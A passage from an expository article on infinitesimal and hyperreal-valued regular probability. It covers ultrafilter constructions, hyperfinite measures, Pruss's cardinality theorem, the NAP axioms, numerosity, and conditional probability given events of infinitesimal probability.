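4. For every set of natural numbers, either the set or its complement is large.
5. No finite set is large.

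A collection that meets all five conditions is a free ultrafilter. Conditions 4 and 5 imply that every cofinite set is large. Conditions 1, 3 and 4 imply that either the set of even numbers or the set of odd numbers is large, but not both.

Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if their terms are equal at a large set of positions. One hyperreal is less than another if its terms are smaller at a large set of positions. Condition 3 makes equality transitive. If a equals b on one large set and b equals c on another, then a equals c on the intersection, which is also large. Condition 4 makes any two hyperreals comparable. The positions divide into three sets, where a is smaller than b, equal to b or larger than b, and exactly one of these sets is large. In the example above, one of the two alternating sequences now equals 0 and the other equals 1, so it is no longer a problem that their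 product is 0.

The axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can give an explicit example, and some probabilities depend on which one is chosen, which critics count against the approach. Curt Schmieden and Detlef Laugwitz avoided the problem in 1958 by counting only the cofinite sets as large. Their system does not need the axiom of choice, but it leaves the two alternating sequences incomparable. Wenmackers points out that a fair lottery based on it would not assign a probability to the even numbers.

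Let e be the hyperreal represented by the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., whose nth term is 1/n. Every term is positive, so e is positive. For any natural number k, the terms are below 1/k from position k + 1 onward. These positions form a cofinite set, which is large, so e is below 1/k. Since this holds for every k, e is an infinitesimal. The sequences with terms 2/n and 1/n² represent 2e and e², respectively, and e² is infinitely smaller than e because e²/e = e. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... represents the infinite number 1/e.

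The sequences 1/n, 2/n and 1/n² all tend to 0. One standard construction of the real numbers treats two sequences as the same number whenever their difference tends to 0, so all three would represent 0. The hyperreals distinguish them because the sequences converge at different rates. De Finetti's finitely additive lottery loses this information. In a lottery with n tickets, the probability that ticket 7 wins is 0 while n is below 7, and then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and so on. This sequence agrees with 1/n from position 7 onward, so it represents e, as does the sequence for every other ticket.

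### Transfer and its limits

Functions and sets of real numbers extend to the hyperreals. The sine of the hyperreal represented by a₁, a₂, a₃, ... is the hyperreal represented by sin a₁, sin a₂, sin a₃, .... The extension of a set S consists of the hyperreals whose terms belong to S at a large set of positions. The natural numbers extend to the hypernatural numbers, which include infinite ones such as 1/e.

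By the transfer principle, the extended functions and sets obey the same first-order laws as the originals. A law is first-order if its "for every" and "there is" refer only to individual numbers, not to arbitrary sets of numbers. For example, every positive real number has a square root, so every positive hyperreal has one too. If e is a positive infinitesimal, its square root is also infinitesimal but infinitely larger than e.

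Transfer turns the Archimedean property of the reals into the statement that for every positive hyperreal x, some hypernatural n makes nx greater than 1. This is compatible with infinitesimals because n may be infinite. The hyperreals don't satisfy the original property, which requires n to be an ordinary natural number.

Some laws about sets of real numbers fail for sets of hyperreals. Every nonempty set of real numbers that has an upper bound has a least upper bound. In the hyperreals, the set of infinitesimals together with 0 has the upper bound 1 but no least upper bound. If an infinitesimal b were the least upper bound, 2b would be a larger infinitesimal. If a number b that is not infinitesimal were the least upper bound, b/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

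Transfer applies only to internal sets. In the ultrapower, an internal set comes from a sequence of ordinary sets A₁, A₂, A₃, and so on. A hyperreal belongs to it if, at a large set of positions n, the hyperreal's nth term belongs to Aₙ. For instance, the interval from 0 to e comes from the intervals from 0 to 1/n. All other sets are external, including the set of infinitesimals. By transfer, every nonempty internal set of hypernaturals has a least element. The infinite hypernaturals have no least element, because if H is infinite, so is H − 1. They therefore form an external set, and so does their complement in the hypernaturals, the set of ordinary natural numbers.

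If every Aₙ is finite, the resulting internal set is hyperfinite, and its size is the hypernatural represented by the sequence of sizes of A₁, A₂, A₃, .... For example, the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... produce the hyperfinite set {1, 2, ..., H}, where H is the infinite number 1/e. By transfer, this set behaves like a finite one. Each of its nonempty internal subsets has a largest element, it has exactly 2^H internal subsets, and one can add up hyperreals over it. Cutland shows that such sums give ordinary integrals. To integrate a continuous function f from 0 to 1, one adds the terms f(k/H) × 1/H for k from 1 to H and takes the standard part.

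### Probability by counting

Let F be a nonempty hyperfinite set, and give each internal subset A of F the probability

P(A) = (number of elements of A) / (number of elements of F).

This is the hyperfinite counting measure, which works like drawing a card from a well-shuffled deck. It is uniform because each element has probability 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements of F. It is regular because a nonempty set has at least one element, so its probability is at least 1/|F|. It is finitely additive because the sizes of disjoint sets add. If |F| is infinite, each outcome has an infinitesimal probability.

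If F is {1, 2, ..., H}, the even numbers in F have probability exactly 1/2 when H is even, and 1/2 − 1/(2H) when H is odd. This is not quite a lottery on the natural numbers, because some tickets have infinite numbers. The ordinary natural numbers form an external set, so the counting measure is not defined for that set.

To measure an ordinary set A of natural numbers, one can instead count the elements of F that belong to the extension of A and divide by H. Each ticket still has probability 1/H. The set of all natural numbers has probability 1, because its extension contains all of F. Every nonempty set of tickets has positive probability, because F contains all the ordinary natural numbers. This gives a uniform, regular and finitely additive probability defined on every set of tickets.

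### Bernstein and Wattenberg's dart

Bernstein and Wattenberg used this method for their dart, which hits a random point in the interval [0, 1). They needed a hyperfinite set F that contains every real number in the interval. The probability of a set A of points is the share of F's elements that belong to the extension of A. Each point has probability 1/|F|, so every nonempty set has positive probability.

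The hyperreals built from ordinary sequences contain no such F. In that construction, F would come from a sequence of finite sets F₁, F₂, F₃, ..., which together contain only countably many real numbers, so F would miss most points of the interval. A larger set of positions solves this. For example, we can use all finite subsets of the interval as the positions and choose an ultrafilter in which, for each point x, the finite sets containing x form a large collection. If the entry at each position is the finite set that labels it, the resulting hyperfinite set contains every x.

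Containing every real point is not enough, because F also contains hyperreal points that are not real, and these can be badly distributed. Korth (1978), in *Application of transfinite numbers and infinitesimals to measure theory*, which follows Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction closely, illustrates this with the rational numbers, whose total length is 0. Adding enough elements of the extension of the rationals to F would give the rationals a large probability. To prevent this, Bernstein and Wattenberg impose further conditions:

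- F does not change when one shifts it by 1/n, for any natural number n, with points that pass 1 reentering at 0.
- Whenever a set A has a length in the standard theory, the standard part of its probability is that length.
- Shifting a set by any real distance changes its probability by at most an infinitesimal.

For every n, the first of these conditions gives exactly equal probabilities to the n pieces of length 1/n that make up the whole interval. This condition alone therefore ensures that the probability of any interval differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal.

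The proof that a suitable F exists starts with ordinary finite sets. Each condition on F requires it to contain a certain point, to be unchanged under a certain shift, or to measure a certain set to within a given error. Bernstein and Wattenberg show that for any finite list of these conditions, some finite set meets them all. One step shows that if a set V has length less than (p + 1)/q, one can choose x so that at most p of the q equally spaced points x, x + 1/q, x + 2/q, ... fall in V. This is possible because the average number over all choices of x is q times the length of V, which is less than p + 1. It follows that in a rich enough hyperreal system, a single hyperfinite set meets all the conditions, with errors smaller than every positive real number.

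This probability is defined for every set of real points in the interval, including Vitali's set V, which cannot be assigned a length. Shifts by rational distances leave F unchanged, so the copies of V shifted by these distances all have exactly the same probability. For any n, there are n copies that do not overlap, so V has probability at most 1/n. Since this holds for every n and V contains at least one point, its probability is a positive infinitesimal. Vitali's contradiction depends on countable additivity, which this probability lacks, so it does not arise. Pruss (2012) lists the properties that remain: finite additivity, an infinitesimal probability for each point, and invariance under shifts except for infinitesimal differences.

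### Nelson's hyperfinite sample spaces

Bernstein and Wattenberg keep the ordinary interval as the sample space and use F to measure its subsets, while Edward Nelson makes the sample space hyperfinite. A dart could then land on any of the H points 0, 1/H, 2/H, ..., (H − 1)/H, each with probability 1/H. *Radically Elementary Probability Theory* (1987) covers several topics in the modern theory of random processes this way, using only finite probability spaces and a small amount of Robinson's theory.

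In Nelson's framework these spaces really are finite. *Internal Set Theory* adds the word "standard" to ordinary mathematics, with axioms for its use, but introduces no new numbers. Every specific object of conventional mathematics is standard, but the ordinary real numbers also include nonstandard ones, some of which are positive but smaller than every standard positive number. A set can therefore be finite in the ordinary sense but have more elements than any standard natural number.

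This makes regularity easy. On a finite space, one can remove any outcome with probability 0 and work with sums throughout. Nelson also keeps the infinitesimals in the final results. Peter Loeb's 1975 construction instead takes standard parts, which removes the infinitesimal probabilities and gives real-valued, countably additive measures. Loeb's method has had many more applications in mathematics.

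The drawback of Nelson's approach is that it assigns no probabilities to a standard infinite set such as the natural numbers, as Wenmackers observes. It replaces God's lottery with a different lottery, one that has a last ticket. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, argue that a physical process with a vast number of trials does not determine which infinite set should represent it, so a hyperfinite set is as legitimate as the natural numbers. This is a good defense when the infinite set is an idealization of something large, but it does not help when the question is about the natural numbers themselves.

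### Other systems

Several other ordered fields contain infinitesimals. The Levi-Civita numbers extend the field generated by one infinitesimal e to allow infinite series and fractional powers, such as 3 + 2√e − e + ..., so every positive number has a square root. John Conway's surreal numbers include all the real numbers and Cantor's infinite ordinals, and they contain a copy of every ordered field.

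Bottazzi and Katz judge that ordered fields other than the hyperreals are not yet powerful enough to model regular probabilities. The small field above handles finite and cofinite events, so their judgment can hold only for richer collections of events. The hyperreals have an advantage there because the transfer principle automatically extends every real function, and every way of counting or summing finite sets, to them. In the other systems, mathematicians have to define such extensions one at a time, and there is no general equivalent of counting a hyperfinite set. One can copy a hyperreal probability into the surreal numbers, but one must first construct it in the hyperreals.

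Bottazzi and Katz point to a recent alternative by Bottazzi and Monroe Eskew that uses a partially ordered extension of the real numbers, in which some pairs of numbers are incomparable.

### Is any field large enough?

Hyperreal-valued probabilities can be regular on sample spaces where real-valued probabilities cannot, but for any particular hyperreal field, a large enough sample space has no regular probability function with values in that field. Hájek describes this as an arms race in which defenders of regularity enlarge the set of probability values and opponents respond with a still larger sample space.

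Pruss proved the underlying theorem in the blog post *cardinality and bayesian regularity* (2012) and published it in *Philosophy of Science* in 2013. It states that regularity fails if there are more outcomes than probability values. For the proof, suppose every outcome has positive probability, and arrange the outcomes in some order. For each outcome x, consider the event that the actual outcome comes before x. If y comes after x, the event for y contains everything in the event for x as well as x itself, so it has a higher probability. Different outcomes therefore give events with different probabilities, so there must be at least as many probability values as outcomes. The argument uses only finite additivity and an ordering of the values, and Pruss later found that a partial ordering is enough.

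Pruss also argues that such large spaces are more than mathematical curiosities, because for any given size one can find a larger set of mutually exclusive possibilities. For example, there might be exactly n universes with no connection in space or time, where each value of n gives a different possibility and n can be any of Cantor's infinite numbers up to some very large one.

Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* (2014), accepts the theorem but denies that it counts against regularity. The objection depends on the assumption that one field must serve for every sample space. Hofweber calls this a rigid view of measurement and argues for a flexible one, on which we choose numbers after seeing what we need to measure. Likewise, the natural numbers are suitable for measuring the sizes of finite collections, even though none of them measures the size of the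 collection of all natural numbers.

For any sample space, there is a hyperreal field that allows a regular probability on all subsets of the space. Hofweber traces this result to Otto Nikodým's work in the 1950s. For any real-valued probability, there is also a regular hyperreal probability that differs from it by at most an infinitesimal wherever the original is defined. Hájek objects that a theory with a free choice of field would look very different from Kolmogorov's. Hofweber answers that, with finite additivity, the only change the axioms need is to replace "the real numbers" with "a hyperreal field large enough for the events".

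A flexible choice of field complicates comparisons between sample spaces. Suppose a lottery ticket has the infinitesimal probability e in one field and a point on a dartboard has the infinitesimal probability d in another. One can embed both fields in a larger one so that e is smaller than d, or so that e is larger. To compare the two probabilities, one must first put the lottery and the dart throw into a single sample space, which seems a reasonable requirement.

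Pruss's example of the universes is harder because someone who leaves open every possible number of universes has too many possibilities to form a set, so no set-sized field is large enough. But Kolmogorov's theory cannot represent these beliefs either, because its sample spaces are also sets. For sample spaces that are sets, even a rigid choice is possible if one accepts the surreal numbers. There are too many surreal numbers to form a set, so Pruss's theorem does not apply to them, and they contain a copy of every hyperreal field.

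### The exact boundary

Mancosu and Massas determine more precisely how many values regularity requires. They call a probability total if every subset of the sample space is an event. Pruss's theorem shows that a probability cannot be both total and regular when there are more outcomes than values. Mancosu and Massas prove that it also cannot be both when there are as many outcomes as values.

They begin their proof by observing that a finitely additive probability is regular exactly when every set has a higher probability than each of its proper subsets. They then use a theorem implicit in a 1904 paper by Ernst Zermelo. If a function f assigns an element of X to every subset of a set X, then some subset has the same value under f as one of its proper subsets. To prove this, start with the empty set and add its value under f. Then add the value of the resulting set, and continue in this way,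 through infinitely many steps if necessary. This process cannot add new elements of X forever, so it eventually reaches a set B whose value is already in B. That element was added as the value of an earlier, smaller set A, so A and B have the same value.

If there are as many outcomes as probability values, we can pair them off and treat a total probability as a function of this kind. Some set then has the same probability as one of its proper subsets, so regularity fails. In fact, κ outcomes have probability 0 if the sample space and the field both have the infinite size κ.

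The hyperreal field built from ordinary sequences has exactly as many members as there are real numbers, which is also the number of points in the dart's interval. Pruss's original theorem does not rule out a total and regular probability for the dart with values in this field, but the stronger theorem does. Bernstein and Wattenberg's field must therefore be larger, which is consistent with the fact that ordinary sequences cannot produce their set F.

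In the other direction, a field as large as the set of all subsets of the sample space is always sufficient. Mancosu and Massas derive this from the construction behind non-Archimedean probability (NAP), the theory of Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers. The question remains open for fields whose size is strictly between that of the sample space and that of its set of subsets. The generalized continuum hypothesis states that no such sizes exist for infinite sets, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. If it is true, an infinite sample space has a total and regular probability in some hyperreal field of size κ exactly when the space is smaller than κ.

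The arms race in its general form depends on totality. If only finite and cofinite sets are events, a countable non-Archimedean field is enough for a sample space of any size. But removing some events does not always avoid the impossibility result. Suppose the outcomes come in pairs, and the events are the sets that contain both members or neither member of each pair. Many subsets are then not events, but the events have the same structure as all the subsets of a space with one outcome for each pair. That space is as large as the original one, so the impossibility result still applies.

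Mancosu and Massas conclude that Hájek and Hofweber both describe the situation correctly. No single hyperreal field can replace the real numbers for every sample space in a theory that requires regularity and gives every subset a probability. But the size of the field is the only serious obstacle, and for any particular lottery or dartboard one can choose a large enough field.

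## Non-Archimedean probability theory: axioms and worked lotteries

Having a large enough field does not determine the probability that the winning ticket is even. Non-Archimedean probability (NAP), published by Benci and colleagues in 2013, provides axioms for regular probabilities on infinite sample spaces and a method for constructing them. Unlike Nelson's theory, NAP keeps ordinary infinite sets as sample spaces. It builds its number field from the finite subsets of the sample space.

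In a companion paper, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers explain that they wanted a theory with four properties, none of which Kolmogorov's theory guarantees. It should be regular, give every subset a probability, have a rule for adding the probabilities of any collection of disjoint events, and allow a uniform probability on a sample space of any size.

### The five axioms

Let Ω be the sample space, let A and B be events, and let λ be any nonempty finite set of outcomes.

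- NAP0 (domain and range): Every subset of Ω is an event, and P(A) belongs to an ordered field that contains the real numbers.
- NAP1 (positivity): P(A) ≥ 0.
- NAP2 (normalization): P(A) = 1 if and only if A = Ω.
- NAP3 (additivity): If A and B are disjoint, P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
- NAP4 (non-Archimedean continuity): For nonempty B, let P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B). Then P(A | λ) is a real number for every λ, and P(A) = J(φ), where φ is the function that takes each λ to P(A | λ). Here J is an operation that turns every real-valued function of λ into a number in the field, leaves constants unchanged, and preserves sums and products.

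Kolmogorov's version of NAP2 requires only that P(Ω) = 1. NAP2 adds that P(A) = 1 only if A = Ω, which makes the probability regular. If P(A) = 0, then by NAP3 the complement of A has probability 1, so the complement is all of Ω and A is empty. The companion paper instead takes regularity as an axiom, which is equivalent.

### A different kind of limit

The first four axioms barely constrain how the probability of an infinite set depends on the probabilities of its members. Kolmogorov's theory constrains this with an axiom of continuity. If the events A₁, A₂, A₃, ... form an increasing sequence with union A, then P(A) is the least upper bound of their probabilities. This cannot hold in a fair lottery where each ticket has infinitesimal probability e. The sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... have probabilities e, 2e, 3e, ..., and these have no least upper bound, because if b is an upper bound,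 so is b − e.

Benci and colleagues therefore look for an equivalent axiom that is easier to adapt. They prove that, given Kolmogorov's other axioms, continuity is equivalent to the following principle about conditional probability. If the events Ω₁, Ω₂, Ω₃, ... grow and together fill Ω, then P(A) is the limit of P(A | Ωₙ) as n increases. For example, the probability that a normally distributed quantity is positive is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that it is positive given that it lies between −n and n.

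NAP4 follows the same idea but conditions on finite sets. This is often impossible in the standard theory because finite sets tend to have probability 0, but in NAP every nonempty finite set has positive probability.

The theory also cannot use the ordinary limit. Given that the winner is one of the first n tickets, ticket 7 has probability 1/n once n is at least 7. In a field with infinitesimals, the sequence 1/n does not approach 0, because every term is larger than the infinitesimal e. It does not approach any other number either, because neighboring terms always differ by more than an infinitesimal.

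The operation J replaces the ordinary limit, and J(φ) can be thought of as the value of φ "at infinity". This generalized limit has the following properties:

- Every real-valued function of λ has a limit, even one that oscillates.
- If two functions agree on every λ that contains some fixed finite set, they have the same limit.
- If two functions differ on every λ that contains some fixed finite set, they have different limits.
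- If a function takes only finitely many values, its limit is one of them.

The companion paper suggests thinking of each P(A | λ) as the result of an experiment with finitely many possible outcomes. P(A) is then an extrapolation from all such experiments.

### From weights to probabilities

To construct a NAP probability, one chooses a sample space Ω, a weight function w that gives each outcome a positive real number, and a fine ultrafilter. The weights determine the probabilities conditional on finite sets:

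P(A | λ) = (total weight of the outcomes in both A and λ) / (total weight of the outcomes in λ).

A function that assigns a real number to each nonempty finite subset λ of Ω represents a number in the same way that a sequence represents a hyperreal, with the subsets as the positions. The ultrafilter is fine if, for each outcome, the finite sets containing that outcome form a large collection, as in the construction for Bernstein and Wattenberg's dart. Hazel Brickhill and Leon Horsten's *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) defines P(A) as the number represented by the function that takes λ to P(A | λ).

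The axioms are easy to check. P(Ω | λ) is 1 for every λ, so P(Ω) = 1. If A and B are disjoint, their conditional probabilities add for every λ, so P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B). If A contains an outcome x, then P(A | λ) is positive for every finite set λ that contains x. Because the ultrafilter is fine, the collection of these sets belongs to it, so P(A) is positive. For a fixed finite set μ, the ratio of P(A ∩ μ | λ) to P(μ | λ) is the same real number for every λ that contains μ, so P(A | μ) is real.

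The construction gives every subset of Ω a probability, including Vitali sets, which have no Lebesgue measure. It can do so because P(A | λ) requires only a finite sum for any A, and every function of λ represents a number.

The 2013 paper describes the same construction in algebraic terms. The functions that represent 0 form an ideal, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by any function, gives another function that represents 0. This ideal is maximal (the only larger ideal contains every function), and dividing the functions by a maximal ideal produces a field. A maximal ideal is fine if, for each outcome x, it contains the function that is 0 when x belongs to λ and 1 otherwise. Fine ideals and fine ultrafilters determine each other.

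Every NAP probability on an infinite sample space arises from such a construction. The weights can be recovered by assigning weight 1 to an outcome x₀. Any other outcome x then has weight r/(1 − r), where r = P({x} | {x, x₀}) is a real number by NAP4. The ratio of any two outcomes' probabilities is therefore a positive real number, so no outcome can be infinitely more likely than another.

NAP4 excludes some reasonable models. Suppose ticket 0 wins if a fair coin lands heads, and otherwise a fair lottery picks the winner from tickets 1, 2, 3, and so on. Ticket 0 then has probability 1/2 and each other ticket has an infinitesimal probability, so NAP4 fails when the sample space is the set of tickets. One can avoid the problem by imagining that the lottery is held however the coin lands, and taking pairs of a coin result and a ticket as the outcomes. "Ticket 0 wins" is then an infinite event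 made up of equally likely pairs.

The number field depends on the sample space, but Benci and colleagues show that one field can serve for all of applied mathematics. They assume there is an uncountable inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. Among the hyperreal fields of the smallest such size, there is essentially only one with a richness property called saturation, and it contains a copy of the field for every smaller infinite sample space. This partly provides the fixed set of values that Hájek wanted, but it does not cover every set.

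### Choosing a family of finite sets

A fair lottery has equal weights, which we can take to be 1. P(A | λ) is then the proportion of λ's members that belong to A. But we can infer little about P(A) from these proportions when A is infinite, because some finite sets contain mostly even numbers and others mostly odd ones.

To get definite answers, Benci and colleagues choose a family Λ of finite sets and an ultrafilter in which Λ is large, so that a function's limit depends only on its values on Λ. Any two members of Λ must both lie inside a single member of Λ, and every outcome must belong to at least one member. The 2013 paper assumes that any ultrafilter in which Λ is large is fine. This is false, because the large collections might be exactly those that contain one particular member of Λ. But every finite set of outcomes lies inside some member of Λ, so there is always a fine ultrafilter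 in which Λ is large.

### The natural numbers

For the lottery on the natural numbers, let Λ consist of the initial segments {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, and so on. The probability of a set A conditional on the first n tickets is the proportion of those tickets that belong to A. For a single ticket, this is 1/n once n is large enough to include that ticket. If α is the generalized limit of n, each ticket has the infinitesimal probability 1/α.

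For any set A, P(A) is 1/α times the generalized limit of the number of members of A up to n. If A has an asymptotic density, P(A) is infinitely close to it, since for any positive real number d, the proportion of numbers up to n that are in A is within d of the density for all but finitely many n. NAP can also assign different probabilities to sets that all have density 0. The squares have a probability of about 1/√α, which is infinitesimal but infinitely larger than the probability of a single ticket. The primes have a probability of about 1/ln α, which is infinitely larger than that of the squares.

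**Even numbers.** The first n numbers include n/2 − c even numbers, where c is 0 if n is even and 1/2 if n is odd. Since c takes only two values, its generalized limit is one of them. Dividing the count's generalized limit by α gives the even numbers probability 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α).

Choosing a smaller family Λ fixes the probability of drawing an even number. If Λ contains only the segments {1, 2, ..., 2m}, the even numbers get exactly 1/2. If it contains only the segments {1, 2, ..., 2m − 1}, they get 1/2 − 1/(2α), and the odd numbers get 1/2 + 1/(2α). Wenmackers and Horsten attribute the odd numbers' infinitesimal advantage to the fact that 1 comes before 2.

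**Multiples of k.** Intuitively, the multiples of 3 should have probability exactly 1/3, the multiples of 4 exactly 1/4, and so on. Taking the generalized limit along the segments {1, 2, ..., m!} gives the multiples of k probability exactly 1/k for every k. Once m is at least k, k divides m!, so exactly m!/k of the first m! numbers are multiples of k. For example, the multiples of 4 make up 0, 0, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4, ... of the first 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, ... numbers. All terms from the fourth onward are 1/4, so the generalized limit is 1/4. The numbers that leave any given remainder on division by k also have probability 1/k.

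No choice of Λ can make probability equal density for every set that has a density. If the even numbers have probability exactly 1/2, then by additivity, adding ticket 1 to them gives a set with probability 1/2 + 1/α. But the density of the new set is still 1/2, because one extra number changes the proportion among the first n numbers by 1/n, which tends to 0. In general, if two sets differ by one ticket and one of them has a density, the other has the same density but a different probability, so at most one of the two probabilities can equal that density.

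Taking the standard part of every probability removes these infinitesimal differences and gives a real-valued, finitely additive probability on all sets of natural numbers, which agrees with density wherever density exists. De Finetti accepted this kind of probability and thought that infinitesimals would be "a useless complication of language". Benci and colleagues prefer to keep infinitesimals but regard his solution as equally valid.

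The choice of Λ can change the probability of a set without a density by more than an infinitesimal. The set of numbers with an odd number of digits, mentioned earlier, is an example. Its probability is infinitely close to 1/11 if Λ consists of the segments that end at 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, but infinitely close to 10/11 if the segments end at 10, 1,000, 100,000 and so on.

### The rational numbers

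Kolmogorov's theory does not allow a fair lottery on the rational numbers, because they are countably infinite. NAP allows such a lottery, which can also respect length. Ideally, given that the winner lies in one interval, the probability that it lies in a shorter interval inside that one would be the ratio of the shorter length to the longer.

For each n of the form m!, Benci and colleagues take the fractions with denominator n that lie between −n and n:

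−n, −n + 1/n, ..., −1/n, 0, 1/n, ..., n − 1/n, n.

There are 2n² + 1 of these points. If a and b are rational numbers with a < b, then once m is large enough, n is a multiple of both denominators, so a and b are on the list and the interval [a, b) contains exactly n(b − a) points. The number of points is therefore proportional to the interval's length, and the conditional probabilities are exactly the ratios of the lengths. For instance, given that the winner lies in [0, 3), the probability that it lies in [0, 1) is 1/3.

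The list contains n positive whole numbers. If α is again the generalized limit of n, the probability that the winner is a positive whole number is

α / (2α² + 1),

which is slightly less than 1/(2α). Conditional on this event, the lottery is the same as the lottery on the natural numbers with the segments {1, 2, ..., m!}, so the winner is then even with probability exactly 1/2.

The interval [0, 1) also contains n of the points, so the winner is just as likely to lie in this interval as to be a positive whole number. This equality depends on the choice of Λ. If the points extended from −n² to n², still spaced 1/n apart, conditional probabilities would still match lengths, but a positive whole number would be infinitely more likely than a number in that interval. The length requirement therefore does not determine how likely the whole numbers are.

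### The real numbers

On the real line, a fair lottery cannot match the ratios of lengths exactly. The interval from 0 to 1 is 1/√2 times as long as the interval from 0 to √2 (again with only the left endpoints included). In a fair lottery, the probability of the shorter interval conditional on the longer one is the generalized limit of

(number of points of λ in the shorter interval) / (number of points of λ in the longer interval).

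This is a ratio of whole numbers for every λ that contains a point of the longer interval, so it never equals the irrational number 1/√2. Functions that always differ have different limits, so the conditional probability is not 1/√2. Benci and colleagues call the limits of rational-valued functions hyperrational numbers. Every conditional probability in a fair lottery is hyperrational, whatever family Λ one chooses, so none equals 1/√2, which is not hyperrational.

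The same argument applies to Bernstein and Wattenberg's dart. They count the elements of a hyperfinite set, so their probabilities are ratios of hypernatural numbers and cannot equal 1/√2. Any probability based on counting can therefore match length for all intervals only up to an infinitesimal.

Benci and colleagues show that a fair lottery on the reals can do this well, and can match length exactly when the endpoints are rational. They start with the same equally spaced fractions from −n to n, which divide that interval into 2n² cells of length 1/n. They then choose a nonempty finite set θ of irrational numbers between 0 and 1, shrink it by a factor of n, and put a copy in every cell. If θ has t members, each cell contains t + 1 points, counting its left endpoint but not its right. The family Λ consists of all the finite sets built this way, for every θ and every n of the form m!. Every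 real number belongs to at least one of these sets.

An interval of length L with rational endpoints eventually consists of nL whole cells, so it contains exactly L times as many points as the interval from 0 to 1. An irrational endpoint cuts through a cell. This affects at most two cells, so the number of points differs from nL(t + 1) by at most 2(t + 1). Dividing by n(t + 1), the number of points between 0 and 1, gives L with an error of at most 2/n. In the generalized limit the error is at most 2/α, which is infinitesimal.

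This lottery is also consistent with the lottery on the rationals, since conditioning on a rational winner gives the same probabilities as the rational lottery. A rational winner is possible but has infinitesimal probability, because about one point in t + 1 is rational and t has an infinite generalized limit. Benci and colleagues use a similar family of finite sets for infinite sequences of coin tosses.

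### Numerosity

In a fair lottery with finitely many tickets, dividing the probability of a set by the probability of one ticket gives the number of tickets in the set. Benci and colleagues apply the same rule to infinite lotteries and call the result the set's numerosity. It equals the generalized limit of the number of members the set shares with λ. The numerosity of the natural numbers is α. Benci introduced numerosity in 1995 as a theory of counting, before its use in probability.

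Numerosity preserves Laplace's classical rule that, when all cases are equally likely, a probability is the number of favorable cases divided by the total number of cases. In NAP, P(A) is the numerosity of A divided by the numerosity of Ω.

Numerosity differs from Cantor's cardinality because the two theories generalize different facts about finite sets. Numerosity keeps the Euclidean principle, that a set is larger than any of its proper subsets. Cardinality keeps the Humean principle, that two sets have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. Finite sets satisfy both principles, but infinite sets cannot. For example, the numbers 2, 3, 4, ... are a proper subset of the natural numbers, so by the Euclidean principle there are fewer of them. But adding 1 to each natural number pairs the two sets, so by the Humean principle they have the same size.

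Cantor's cardinality keeps the Humean principle and numerosity keeps the Euclidean one, but asymptotic density satisfies neither, as *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (2024) points out. Density violates the Euclidean principle because adding ticket 1 to the even numbers leaves their density at 1/2. It violates the Humean principle because the even numbers have a lower density than the natural numbers, although the two sets can be paired one to one. The table below compares the three measures, using the segments {1, 2, ..., m!} for numerosity and ℵ₀ for Cantor's smallest infinite cardinal.

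| Set | Cardinality | Density | Numerosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten numbers | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The square numbers | ℵ₀ | 0 | √α, rounded down |
| The even numbers | ℵ₀ | 1/2 | α/2 |
| The even numbers and 1 | ℵ₀ | 1/2 | α/2 + 1 |
| All numbers except 1 | ℵ₀ | 1 | α − 1 |
| All natural numbers | ℵ₀ | 1 | α |

Numerosities also obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the example of the integers, whose numerosity is one more than twice that of the positive integers, with the extra 1 counting the number 0. In Cantor's arithmetic, by contrast, adding 1 to ℵ₀ or doubling it leaves it unchanged.

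Each ticket cannot have probability 1/ω, where ω is Cantor's first infinite ordinal, because Cantor's infinite numbers have no reciprocals. The companion paper also objects that the set of even numbers must have an infinite size smaller than that of the set of all natural numbers. This is impossible if the set of natural numbers has size ω, because ω is the smallest infinite ordinal.

*Evaluating the Infinite* argues that neither cardinality nor numerosity is the more correct measure of size, because each represents a different aspect of the ordinary idea of size. This answers the objection that numerosity is an artificial substitute for cardinality. For probability, however, cardinality is the wrong guide. If sets with the same cardinality always had the same probability, a dart would be as likely to land in the left half of an interval as in the whole of it.

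However, the Euclidean principle does not give every set a definite size. According to *Numbers and numerosities* (2025), any way of counting that satisfies the principle must include the ordinary counting of finite sets, but this counting can be extended to infinite sets in many ways. For example, in McCall and Armstrong's choice between the even numbers and the multiples of three, initial segments make the even numbers the better bet, with a probability of about 1/2 against about 1/3. But the Euclidean principle does not rank the two sets, because neither contains the other.

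A different family of finite sets can reverse the ranking. Suppose the nth set contains the first n numbers together with the first n² odd multiples of three. The multiples of three then have probability infinitely close to 1, and the even numbers have infinitesimal probability. All five axioms still hold, and all tickets are equally likely. The reason to rank the even numbers higher is that initial segments follow the usual order of the tickets.

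## Conditional probability when the condition has infinitesimal probability

The ratio formula, P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), leaves P(A | B) undefined when P(B) is 0. A regular probability assigns 0 only to the empty set, so any possible event can serve as a condition.

Suppose a reliable witness to a fair lottery on the natural numbers reports that the winning ticket is 3, 8, 20, 51 or 700. If each ticket has the infinitesimal probability e, the reported event has probability 5e, and the probability of ticket 8 given the report is e/(5e) = 1/5, whatever the value of e. In de Finetti's lottery, ticket 8 and the reported event both have probability 0, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Benci and colleagues also allow unequal weights. If one of the five tickets has weight 2 and the other four have weight 1, the ticket of weight 2 has probability 2/6, or 1/3, given the report.

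The ratio of two infinitesimals can itself be infinitesimal. If the witness reports only that the winning number is a square, each square gets a probability of about 1/√α, where 1/α is the probability of a single ticket. This is still infinitesimal, but infinitely larger than 1/α. Every event compatible with the report keeps a positive probability, so we can condition again on a second report. If that report narrows the squares down to two, each gets probability 1/2.

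### Hájek's case against the ratio

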